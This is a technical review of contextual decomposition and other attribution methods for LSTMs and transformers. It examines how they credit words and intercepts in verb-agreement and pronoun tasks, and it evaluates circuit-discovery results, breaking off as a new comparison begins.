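Over all orders, the choice of number depends heavily on the subject. With the intercept first, it barely does, and in simple sentences the plural is more common after a singular subject. Jumelet and colleagues say that the pattern stays the same because singular sentences do worse than plural ones under both rules. That is true of the accuracies, but a program that ignored the subject and picked the plural about 84% of the time would also do worse on singular sentences, and we would learn nothing about subjects from it.

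The decoder intercept may be responsible for the preference for the plural. Putting the gate intercepts first tends to give them larger shares, which ¬INTERCEPT then discards, so less of the subject's contribution remains. The decoder intercept, which these figures include and which favours plural verbs on average, would then decide most cases, even though the experiment is meant to show what happens without intercepts. Fixed-order results without the decoder intercept would settle this, but Jumelet and colleagues report results without it only for the full set of orders.

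Any estimate of how much singular nouns contribute also depends on the order of the inputs, although the existence of a singular default does not. In simple sentences, the singular subject alone yields the right verb 73.3% of the time over all orders, but 100% of the time with the intercept first. The lower figure had seemed to show that singular nouns provide too little information.

### Adding and subtracting

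Nobody knows the correct division of credit in a language model, so Arras, Osman and colleagues (*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, 2019) used a task where the right answer is obvious. An LSTM with a single hidden unit reads a list of numbers, two of which are marked, and learns either to add the marked numbers or to subtract the later one from the earlier one. They trained 50 networks for each operation and kept only those that had learned it almost perfectly.

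In addition, each marked number should receive credit equal to its own value. In subtraction, the second number's credit should have the opposite sign. All other numbers should get nothing. This table gives the correlation between each marked number and its credit, in percent:

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
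| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | −25.9 | −50.0 |
| LRP, all credit to the content | 99.995 | 99.995 | 98.5 | −99.3 |
| LRP, credit split evenly | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 |
| Gradient × input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 97.9 | −98.8 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.0 | −69.0 |

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, and occlusion sets an input to zero and records how much the output changes.

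Contextual decomposition is the best method on addition and one of the worst on subtraction, where it gets the sign wrong for the first number. It assigns only about half of the credit to the two marked numbers. Its results also vary widely between networks that solve the same task equally well, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 percentage points.

Addition doesn't require the network to know which number came first. Subtraction does, and an LSTM uses its gates to keep track of this. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates are saturated, meaning so far open or closed that their inputs hardly affect them any more, and that this makes the division inaccurate. The shares still add up in that case, but they can be badly misplaced. Suppose the context contributes 10 to a gate and the phrase contributes 3. The phrase's share is

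$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\sigma(3)-\sigma(0)\big] + \big[\sigma(13)-\sigma(10)\big]\Big) = 0.226
$$

The decomposition attributes the gate's opening to the phrase, but the gate would have been wide open without it. If the phrase contributed nothing, the gate's value would drop by only 0.00004.

The interaction set may also be part of the problem. Arras and colleagues tested Murdoch's released code with one line changed, so their result applies to original CD. In subtraction, how the network processes the second number depends on its memory of the first. Original CD removes every product that mixes the number in focus with its context, and those could easily be the products that matter most.

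The set IN, which was used for the figures for the subject alone, keeps some of these products by the same rule as the version of LRP that did almost perfectly here. This gives some reason to expect IN to do better on subtraction, but that is a guess until someone runs the test. The row for evenly split credit is also a reason for caution about the equal splitting in diagNNose's later code, although LRP and Shapley averages split products by different procedures.

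Order matters in verb agreement, as it does in subtraction but not in addition. *The boys near the car* and *the car near the boys* contain the same words but need different verb forms, so an LSTM can't get both right without some record of the order. A decomposition method that fails when order matters is therefore risky to use for studying agreement.

### Deleting words

Contextual decomposition did much better in a second test by Arras and colleagues, on an LSTM that sorts movie reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words per sentence, starting with those the method being tested rated as supporting the correct class most. If a method identifies the right words, removing them should quickly reduce the network's accuracy.

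They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0. A version of occlusion scored 100, because it ranks words by nearly the same procedure as the test. Contextual decomposition scored 92, close to the best version of LRP (97) and well ahead of gradient × input (66). They then took sentences that the network had misclassified and removed the words that counted most against the correct class. Here contextual decomposition scored 36, LRP 49 and gradient × input 31.

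These results come from a trained network with real sentences, so they help balance the evidence from the subtraction task. They show that the method can find influential words, especially ones that support a prediction. But removing words in order of their scores tests only the ranking. The argument for a default also depends on how large the words' contributions are compared with the intercepts', which this test can't check because an intercept can't be removed from a sentence.

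### The same phrase in another sentence

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that the inside part doesn't depend on the phrase alone. They want a phrase to have the same importance in every sentence, so that an analyst can measure what combining two phrases adds to their separate importance. Contextual decomposition doesn't meet this requirement, because a phrase's share of a gate also depends on the input from the context, whichever rule sets the order.

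The effect seems to show in the verb results. Pruning to the subject is supposed to remove the second noun's influence. Yet over all orders, ¬INTERCEPT does 12 percentage points worse on singular subjects when the second noun is plural, so that noun still appears to affect the result.

Jin and colleagues repair this by sampling. They train a small language model to suggest other words for the positions around the phrase, run the network on these variants, and average the phrase's effect over the contexts they produce:

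$$
\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big]
$$

Here β and γ are the inputs from the phrase and the context. The experiments replaced ten neighbouring words and used 20 samples for each phrase. For example, suppose a phrase contributes 1 to a tanh, and the context contributes −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The original method gives the phrase a share of 0.762 in the first two cases and 0.482 in the third. Sampling gives it the average effect, 0.575, in all three cases.

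The evaluation used LSTMs for three tasks: movie reviews, Yelp reviews, and finding relations between people or organisations in a text. The figures for words are correlations with the weights of a simple model that ignores word order, and those for phrases are correlations with human ratings.

| Method | Movie reviews, words | Movie reviews, phrases | Yelp, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
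| Contextual decomposition | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| The same with sampling | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Running the network on the phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |

Sampling improves all four figures. The last row raises more doubt about contextual decomposition, because feeding the phrase to the network and reading its output, with no decomposition, does better on three of the four measures. Jin and colleagues call this baseline "naive however neglected".

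Whether context-independence is desirable depends on the purpose. The subject may matter less in *the boys near the cars* than in *the boys near the car*, because *cars* is also plural. An explanation of a single prediction should arguably reflect that. Dependence on context becomes a problem when a reader takes "subject alone" to describe what the subject would do without the other words.

The sampling method is also poorly suited to finding a default. It credits the phrase with every product it takes part in, even if the phrase only opened the gate. Its formula has only two parts, so an analyst would have to add a third for the intercepts.

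### A preference that isn't there

Comparing percentages of two different logits, which was already risky for verbs, can even create a preference out of nothing. If a word adds 2 to the logits of both *he* and *she*, it cannot affect the choice between them. But if the logits are 10 for *he* and 8 for *she*, the formula that Jumelet and colleagues use for pronouns gives

$$
\frac{2}{10} - \frac{2}{8} = -0.05
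$$

which counts as a preference for *she*. If the word lowers both logits by 2, the result is +0.05, a preference for *he*.

At least two details of the published results could come from this. Jumelet and colleagues report that the words around the nouns slightly favor the male pronoun, and compare this preference to the singular bias of words like *near*. The decoder intercept alone puts *he* 1.66 ahead of *she*, so words that lowered both logits equally would often produce such a pattern.

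They also found that female nouns affect *she* more strongly than male nouns affect *he*. With the logits above, a male noun that adds 2 only to *he* scores +0.20, while a female noun that adds 2 only to *she* scores −0.25. The female noun looks stronger, although both nouns shift the choice between *he* and *she* by the same amount.

The ratio is even less reliable when a logit is close to zero or negative. For example, a contribution of 1 to a logit of −2 counts as −50%, so it appears to count against the word even though it raises the logit.

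Murdoch and colleagues had avoided all this in 2018 by subtracting one raw score from the other. The pruned predictions aren't affected either.

### Pruned predictions and real ones

The LSTM computes every gate from the complete sentence, and the analyst splits the result afterwards. Because the LSTM never runs on the inside part alone, an accuracy of 93% for the subject alone is not the accuracy of any actual network.

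In simple sentences, the LSTM reads only the subject, such as *The boy*, before the verb, so pruning can be compared with a real run on the same words. Pruning to the subject gives the right verb in 73.3% of the singular sentences, while the unpruned network gets 100%. The results can differ because pruning discards some of the effects of the intercepts and initial states, all of which the real run keeps. The 73.3% therefore doesn't predict what the network would do if it saw only the subject.

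Changing the input has its own drawbacks. On the subtraction task, occlusion gave only a quarter of the credit to the two marked numbers. Arras and colleagues think the network handled the changed input poorly because it was trained only on inputs with two marked numbers, and occlusion left one. A language model might have a similar problem with a sentence that is missing its subject.

Testing an intercept requires changing the network. This is easy for the decoder intercept because the output layer adds it last, so subtracting it from the logits gives exactly what the network would compute if the intercept were zero. The finding that this intercept makes *he* 5.3 times as likely as *she*, other things being equal, therefore doesn't depend on how the decomposition divides credit, which makes it the most secure part of the evidence for a masculine default.

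Gate intercepts are harder to check. In the earlier example of a gate with inputs of 2, −1 and 1, the intercept's share is 0.177, averaged over all orders. Setting the intercept to zero lowers the gate by 0.150, from 0.881 to 0.731. These two figures are close for one gate, but changing the gate also changes the hidden state, which changes every gate at the next word. Pruning doesn't account for these later effects, so by the time the network reaches the verb, its results could be very different from those of a real intervention.

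### The case for the method from sentiment analysis

Most of the direct evidence in favour of contextual decomposition comes from Murdoch and colleagues. They trained an LSTM and a logistic regression model, which gives each word a fixed weight, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On movie reviews, contextual decomposition's scores for single words had a correlation of 0.758 with these weights. The best of the four other methods, integrated gradients, reached 0.724, and the rest reached 0.510 or less. On Yelp reviews, the correlation for contextual decomposition was 0.520, slightly below the 0.560 of an earlier method of Murdoch's.

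*Beyond Word Importance* focuses more on phrases whose sentiment opposes that of the whole text. In *used to be my favorite*, contextual decomposition rates *my favorite* as strongly positive and *used to be* as strongly negative, while the other methods rate *favorite* as neutral or negative. A wider test used movie reviews in which human labels gave a long phrase the opposite sentiment to the whole review. It measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

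The method also captured negation. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase like *isn't a bad film* and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the part it negates. The remainder clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative. With occlusion, the two groups overlapped.

Arras and colleagues object to the comparison with word weights because the simpler model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They object similarly to the phrase labels, which ignore the rest of the sentence. A high correlation could mean that a method gives words sensible scores without showing how the LSTM used them. The LSTM might treat *favorite* as negative after *used to be*. Methods that rate it as negative would then be right about the network, even though their scores look wrong to a human reader.

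This objection is strong, but it doesn't make the sentiment results worthless. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the movie reviews correctly and the simpler model 83.2%, so word order can't have mattered much in most reviews. For those reviews, the word weights are a reasonable standard. But that makes the test similar to the addition task, where contextual decomposition also did well, so it provides little evidence about tasks like subtraction. The figures from Jin and colleagues, both those against contextual decomposition and those for their repair, have the same weakness because they use the same kinds of comparison.

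### Newer tests for gated networks

Later evaluations have left out contextual decomposition, but they suggest ways to test it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so it was known exactly how they worked. All five methods in the study, including LRP, gave wrong explanations for at least one network. Saturation was again a problem. As the gates of a counting network got closer to fully open, its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, but the proportion of test strings for which LRP gave blank results at points where the count was zero rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. LRP's success on the subtraction task therefore doesn't guarantee that its explanations will be right for other networks either.

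Hao suggests testing contextual decomposition in the same way, which would suit the question of defaults well. A researcher could build one LSTM that stores both singular and plural, and another that stores only plural and otherwise defaults to singular. If INTERCEPT\* found a default in the second network but not the first, we would have much more reason to believe what it finds in a trained network.

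Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, distinguish two qualities that the sentiment tests do not separate. An explanation is plausible if it matches human intuition, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. To test plausibility, they checked whether the highest-scoring noun has the number or gender that the model predicts. For pronouns, they used 1,000 of Jumelet and colleagues' sentences with unambiguous nouns. Guessing would pass half the time on these sentences, while three gradient-based methods applied to the same LSTM passed 40.3%, 88.1% and 98.4% of the time.

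Passing such a test wouldn't confirm a default, because the test compares nouns only with each other, not with the intercepts. Ding and Koehn's faithfulness test is more useful here. They replace *nun* with *woman* and *son* with *boy*, and expect the importance of each position to stay about the same. Their test is less strict than that of Jin and colleagues, since the new words keep the gender of the old ones, and it would be easy to apply to contextual decomposition.

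Jumelet and Zuidema, two of the three researchers who developed GCD, returned to the problem of faithfulness in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023). They trained small LSTMs on artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes. Such a network must have learned the rules of the language, so a good method should find strong interactions between the symbols that the rules connect. One language consists of correctly nested brackets of two types. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a method that removes pairs of symbols scored 0.684 when it replaced them with zeros and 1.000 when it replaced each bracket with the matching bracket of the other type.

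The baseline, which stands in for a missing word, can therefore matter as much as the method. But the results didn't carry over to a large transformer trained to judge English sentences, where zeros were among the best baselines. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem", meaning that a method that is faithful on a small artificial task may not be faithful on natural language. For the same reason, the subtraction task provides only limited evidence about an LSTM with 1,300 units.

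Contextual decomposition has a baseline of its own. It starts each gate from a total input of zero, so a word that hasn't been added yet counts as a list of zeros. In the first layer of an LSTM, though, zero has no special meaning. One can add the same list of numbers $\delta$ to the vectors of all words and subtract its effect from the intercepts:

$$
W(x+\delta) + (b - W\delta) = Wx + b
$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible sentence, but the intercepts and the shares are different.

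Suppose a singular noun contributes 0.5 to a candidate state, a plural noun contributes −0.5, and the intercept is 0. After a singular noun, the value is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$, all of which is attributed to the noun. If we lower both contributions by 1 and raise the intercept to 1, the value is still 0.462, but the intercept's share is now 0.843 and the noun's share is −0.381. If positive values favour the singular, the noun now counts as evidence against the singular instead of for it, and the network appears to have a strong singular default.

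A trained LSTM has one particular set of intercepts, but other sets could produce the same behaviour, so part of what GCD attributes to the first layer's intercepts could equally be attributed to all the word vectors. One remedy is to choose $\delta$ so that the average word vector, weighted by word frequency, is zero before the analysis starts. The intercepts would then represent the effect of an average word, and a default would be a preference that remains when the words contribute nothing beyond that average. Running INTERCEPT\* on both the original network and this shifted copy would show how much the singular default depends on whether the constants are stored in the intercepts or the word vectors.

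## Applying the decomposition to transformers

A transformer, which has no cell or forget gate, keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to these vectors. These sums are easy to split between the phrase in focus and the rest. But a transformer also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the sentence, so the analyst again has to decide how to split each product.

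### What has to be divided

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. To choose a verb after *The boys near the car*, the model uses the vector at *car*, so some attention layer has to bring the number of *boys* there. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query $q$ for the position that receives information, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every position $i$ it can read from. Its output is a weighted sum of the values:

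$$
\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad\qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i
$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the function that produces the weights is the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

An attention weight $\alpha_i$ works much like an LSTM gate, except that the weights of a head always add up to 1, so more attention to one word means less to the others. The analyst has to split the product of query and key, then the softmax, then the product of weight and value.

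Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a similar size. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and usually a learned constant. The output is hard to split between the phrase and the context because the divisor depends on both. For example, if the phrase contributes (2, −2) to a vector of two numbers and the context contributes (1, −1), the total of (3, −3) has a standard deviation of 3, so the output before the learned scale is (1, −1). An analyst who treats the divisor as fixed attributes two thirds of that output to the phrase. But without the phrase, the divisor would have been 1 and the output would have been the same.

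A feed-forward layer multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The activation function poses the same problem as the LSTM's tanh, and averaging over orders can solve it here too. Many recent models also multiply the activations by a second set of values computed from the same vector, so the decomposition has to handle a product like that of a gate and its content in the LSTM.

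### Results on BERT

The study in which Jin and colleagues proposed sampling different contexts for a phrase also applied contextual decomposition to BERT. They did not decompose the softmax, so each attention weight keeps its actual value and only the vectors it multiplies need to be decomposed. For short phrases, they also did not decompose the divisor in layer normalisation, assuming that a few words hardly change it, and this improved their results.

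The test was the same as for their LSTMs, with a simple model's word weights and human ratings of phrases as the standards:

| Method, applied to BERT | Movie reviews, words | Movie reviews, phrases | Yelp, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.005 |
| Singh and colleagues' version | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.203 |
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.378 | 0.765 |
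| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| Occlusion with sampling | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.697 | 0.798 |

Plain contextual decomposition does far worse here than on the LSTMs, where it reached 0.623 on words in movie reviews and 0.651 on relations.

Part of the drop may come from BERT itself. BERT classified 92% of the movie reviews correctly, compared with 82% for the LSTM, and some of that advantage may come from using context that the simple model ignores. If so, a faithful explanation of BERT would match the simple model's weights less well. Sampling averages the scores over contexts, which makes them more like fixed word weights. This would raise the correlation even if the scores described the original prediction no better.

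This explanation is plausible for movie reviews, since occlusion also keeps the original context and does just as badly on words. It fails for relations, where occlusion reaches 0.765 without sampling, while contextual decomposition is practically at zero. Something in the decomposition must have gone wrong on that task.

The second row of the table shows results for a simpler rule from Singh and colleagues, which replaces the average over orders by applying the activation function to the phrase's part alone, $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$. On the LSTMs, this version did worse than the original on all four measures, scoring only 0.029 on relations. On BERT, it did better on all four. So even if the interaction set IN were the best choice for an LSTM, it might not be the best for a transformer.

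### The equations of CD-T

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, divide the softmax as well. Their method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), starts by splitting the vector at every position into an inside part β and an outside part γ, then carries both through the network.

Queries, keys and values all come from multiplying by a matrix $W$ and, in many models, adding an intercept $b$. CD-T divides the intercept between the two parts in proportion to their absolute sizes, the rule that Singh and colleagues used for images:

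$$
\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b \qquad\qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b
$$

Next come the attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax. Only the product of an inside query and an inside key counts as inside:

$$
s_i^\beta = \frac{q^\beta\cdot k_i^\beta}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad s_i^\gamma = s_i - s_i^\beta
$$

If *boys* supplies the key and *car* supplies the query, their product goes to the outside part. This follows Murdoch and colleagues' original rule, which excludes anything that involves the context.

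CD-T then applies the softmax to the inside scores as if they were the only ones, and the outside part gets whatever is left of the true weight:

$$
\alpha_i^\beta = \mathrm{softmax}(s^\beta)_i \qquad\qquad \alpha_i^\gamma = \alpha_i - \alpha_i^\beta
$$

The head's output follows the same pattern:

$$
y^\beta = \sum_i \alpha_i^\beta v_i^\beta \qquad\qquad y^\gamma = y - y^\beta
$$

A final matrix turns $y$ into the vector that the head adds at its position, and the first rule decomposes this step. In models that predict the next word, a mask removes later positions before the softmax. Hsu and colleagues refer to the earlier papers for other components, and their paper does not state a rule for layer normalisation.

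They describe these equations as free of approximation, which is true in the sense that β and γ always add up to the real output. But γ is defined as the remainder, so the two would add up whatever formula was chosen for β.

### An example with four positions

Suppose a head can read from four positions. The phrase in focus occupies one of them and supplies a value of 2. The head puts nearly all its attention there, with a true weight of 0.97, but the context alone is responsible for this, because the phrase contributes nothing to the attention scores:

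| | Phrase's position | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 4.57 | 0 |
| True weight | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Inside score | 0 | 0 |
| Inside weight in CD-T | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value from the phrase | 2 | 0 |

The softmax of four zeros is 0.25 at each position, so CD-T assigns the phrase 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Keeping the true weights fixed assigns it 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, which is the phrase's full contribution to the head's output. CD-T assigns the remaining 1.44 to the outside part.

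The phrase gets the same credit even when the head barely attends to it. If the true attention weight were 0.01, the phrase would contribute only 0.02 to the head's output, but CD-T would still credit it with 0.5 and offset the excess by assigning −0.48 to the outside part. The credit does depend on the length of the text. With twenty positions, the inside weight would be 0.05, and the phrase would get 0.1 however much the head attended to it.

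Attention has the same problem with gated products as the LSTM, with the value as the content and the attention weight as the gate. CD-T handles it roughly as original CD does, with the uniform weight of 0.25 in place of the intercept. The equivalent of IN credits the phrase with its content regardless of what set the attention weight, which gives 1.94. Splitting each product equally would give 0.97.

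When all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $n$ positions gives each position a weight of $1/n$, which corresponds to the sigmoid's unassigned 0.5. CD-T always assigns this $1/n$ to the phrase. The inside weights are themselves a softmax, so they sum to 1 however little the phrase affects the attention, and the outside weights sum to 0.

The situation in this example arises whenever a single word is in focus. In the first layer, the vector at *car* contains nothing from *boys*, so the inside part of the query is zero. This makes all the inside scores zero and the inside weights uniform. The effect is less extreme in later layers. If the phrase accounts for a tenth of the query and a tenth of the key, its part of a score of 4.57 is only about 0.046, which gives an inside weight of 0.26 instead of the uniform 0.25.

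Holding the attention weights fixed seems better for verb number, for the same reason as the content rule in the LSTM. The plural came from *boys*, even if *car* directed the attention. The drawback is also the same, because *car* gets no credit for directing the attention.

### Tracing components instead of words

Hsu and colleagues didn't use CD-T to score words. They used it to find circuits, meaning small sets of model components that are enough to perform a task. The source of a contribution is an attention head, not a phrase. Its inside part is the difference between its activity on the present input, $a(s)$, and its average activity over some set of texts, $\mu(s)$:

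$$
\beta_s = a(s) - \mu(s) \qquad\qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)
$$

CD-T carries these parts forward to a target. At first the target is the model's output, and the analyst scores each head by its contribution to the task. The highest-scoring heads then become the targets of the next round, which looks for earlier heads that feed into them. For these internal targets the score compares the total sizes of the two parts:

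$$
R(s,t) = \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}
$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. After each round, the program removes heads that lower the circuit's performance. It stops once the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves. Each division takes about as much computation as running the model once.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand:

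- Indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete *When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to* with *Mary*.
- Greater-than, in which the same model completes a sentence about something that lasted from one year to another and has to choose a later year.
- Docstring, in which a small transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

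Their main measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random head from the hand-found circuit above a random head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also tested two established methods, ACDC and EAP. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It took hours, while CD-T took seconds, and its overlap with the hand-found circuit was no better. EAP estimates the same effects from gradients. It ran about as fast as CD-T but did slightly worse on the two GPT-2 tasks.

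The abstract also describes the circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", which sounds like an 80% higher score. The test behind this phrase checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 80% of the random circuits sampled. Faithfulness here is the proportion of the full model's performance that the circuit retains, measured from the performance with all heads disabled:

$$
\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}
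$$

where $m$ is the average task score of the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, or the model with no working heads. CD-T's circuits passed against random circuits that contained up to about 60% of the model's nodes on the GPT-2 tasks, and up to 80% on Docstring. Their own sizes were 0.4% of the nodes for indirect objects, where a node is a head at one particular position, 5.5% of the heads for greater-than, and 31.3% for Docstring.

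Beating most random sets of heads is a low bar, but doing so with far fewer heads is more impressive. On the greater-than task, 5.5% means eight of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. With only these heads active, the task score fell from 0.817 to 0.761, and the rate of correct answers fell from 99.2% to 98.1%. The set of heads found by hand had a task score of 0.768. All the feed-forward layers stayed intact, though, so this isn't evidence that eight heads do the task alone.

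The faithfulness figure for the greater-than task may be wrong. The reported score with all heads disabled is −2.095, which is impossible because the score is a difference between two sums of probabilities and can't fall below −1. The same number appears in the Docstring results, so it is probably a copying error. If it was also used in the calculation, the circuit's faithfulness would come out as 0.98, whereas a disabled score of zero would give 0.93.

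On Docstring, the circuit's average score is 3.235, against 3.661 for the full model, which corresponds to a faithfulness of 0.93. But the circuit gets only 57% of the answers right, on examples selected because the full model gets all of them right. A circuit can reproduce the model's average preference while failing on many individual inputs. The claim that CD-T "perfectly" replicates the model with fewer nodes than EAP also refers to average faithfulness reaching 1, so the circuit may still fail on individual inputs at that point.

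At equal size, the hand-found circuits were still more faithful than those of CD-T or EAP. Hsu and colleagues also list some limits. They searched only for circuits of attention heads, and had to tune choices such as how many heads to keep in each round. Their relevance score also has no sign, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as high as one that supports it. This helped on the indirect-object task, where the hand-found circuit includes such heads and other methods tend to miss them, but it would be a serious defect for a choice between singular and plural.

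None of the three tasks involves verb number or pronoun gender. They also don't test whether CD-T gives the right amount of credit to a word, since the comparison with hand-found circuits depends only on how it ranks heads. A rule that gave every head a quarter of its proper credit would produce the same ranking and do equally well. CD-T's success at finding circuits therefore doesn't resolve the discrepancy between 0.5 and 1.94.

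### Later uses of CD-T

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapted CD-T to classify the sentiment of ordinary Indonesian sentences, using two small Llama models. They replaced the unsigned score with one that subtracts the average contribution to the wrong labels from the contribution to the correct label $y_c$:

$$
R = \beta(y_c) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq y_c} \beta(y)
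$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. With two verb forms as the labels, this becomes the contribution to *greet* minus the contribution to *greets*, which is the raw difference that Jumelet and colleagues' percentages obscured. For earlier layers, they measure how far a contribution points in the direction that separates the correct label from the others. This score would suit a study of number agreement better than the original one.

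Nur'aini and colleagues also changed the average $\mu$, computing it over ordinary sentences with equal numbers of each label. In all three of the original tests, the average came from specially altered prompts, for instance with random names in place of Mary and John. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless say that CD-T needs no manually crafted examples, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that work without contrasting prompts. The choice of sentences matters for defaults because whatever the average contains counts as background. If 70% of the sentences had singular subjects, $\mu$ would lean towards the singular, and a singular subject would seem to contribute less than a plural one.

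To test the selected heads, they replaced their activity with its average and measured the relative drop in accuracy:

| Heads replaced | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Heads chosen by CD-T | 52.8% | 53.9% |
| Random heads from outside that set | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Heads with negative scores | 3.9% | 31.3% |

The chosen heads, about 63 of 512 in the smaller model and 53 of 672 in the larger one, clearly matter for the task. The sign of a head's score is less reliable than the selection of heads. Heads with negative scores are supposed to work against the correct label, so removing them should raise accuracy, but in the larger model it lowered accuracy by almost a third (last row). Other heads may have depended on them in ways that the score doesn't capture.

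In a broader comparison, *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) ran six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, ranking feed-forward layers together with attention heads. CD-T was the fastest, at 25 seconds, and its circuit scored 0.894 and 1.000 on two measures of faithfulness. But its top 15 components included none of the 15 best-known heads from the circuit found by hand, while three methods from the EAP family recovered nine or ten of them.

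This doesn't contradict the 97% that Hsu and colleagues reported, because they ranked heads only against other heads. CD-T ranked all twelve of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layers in its top fifteen, probably because its score measures the size of a contribution and these layers may make large contributions to almost anything. An analyst may learn little about the task from a circuit that keeps all of them, even if the circuit works well.

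Seth and colleagues also used the rankings to decide which parts of a Llama model to remove. After they removed 30% of the model using CD-T's rankings, it retained 50.2% of its original accuracy on yes-or-no questions, slightly less than the 51.9% it retained after random removal. They ran this test once, on one model. Removal guided by EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that recovered nine of the known heads, preserved only 57.1%, so a poor result in this test is weak evidence about whether a method explains a particular behaviour.

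The standards of comparison are also unreliable. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC finds a different circuit, with little loss of quality, when the heads within a layer are renumbered, and EAP finds a different one when the names in the indirect-object sentences are changed. If several circuits can perform a task about equally well, a method can miss the hand-found one and still describe the model correctly.

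### Keeping the attention weights fixed

Other recent methods treat the attention weights as fixed instead of decomposing them. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each vector into any number of parts, such as one for each input word, and runs a single forward pass in which every part uses the model's true attention weights. It also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as fixed. In the example with four positions, DePass would attribute the full 1.94 to the phrase.

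Feed-forward layers are where DePass makes its own debatable choice. It keeps each unit's true activation and divides it among the parts in proportion to

$$
\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}
$$

where $a_m$ is part $m$'s contribution to the unit's input. The shares add up to 1, so the parts reconstruct the model's vectors exactly. But suppose there are five words, of which one contributes 2 to the input and the others contribute nothing. The first word gets 65% of the activation, and each of the others gets 9% for doing nothing. CD-T's softmax has the same flaw, in that an input of zero doesn't lead to a share of zero. A share also can't be negative here, so a word that holds a unit back still gets part of its output. The Shapley average avoids both problems.

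Hong and colleagues tested the method by masking the words it ranked highest. On factual questions and indirect-object sentences, this lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking words chosen by six gradient-based or attention-based methods. When they kept only the top-ranked words instead, all the methods did about equally well.

DePass can also trace an internal direction back to the words that activate it. In the DePass paper's experiments, a trained probe detects false content in the model's vectors, DePass identifies the words responsible, and those words are masked. In one test, a false statement before the question reduced a Llama-2 model's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the words that DePass picked raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that applies the probe to each word's own vector. DePass did better in ten of twelve such comparisons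 across six models. Researchers could apply the same method to a direction for plural number to see whether the subject, the attractor or something else activates it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has also been applied to transformers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses it to approximate activation patching, an experiment that replaces a component's activity with its value on a contrasting sentence and measures how the output changes. A common shortcut estimates this change from gradients. *RelP* replaces the gradients with relevance coefficients and holds attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant. For gated products in feed-forward layers, it splits the relevance equally between gate and content.

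On 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, the effects of real patching in GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers had a correlation of 0.006 with the gradient estimates and 0.956 with the RelP estimates. Agreement with patching is stronger evidence than a match with word weights, because patching changes what the model does. However, RelP changes several rules at once, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of fixed attention weights.

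The four approaches differ as follows:

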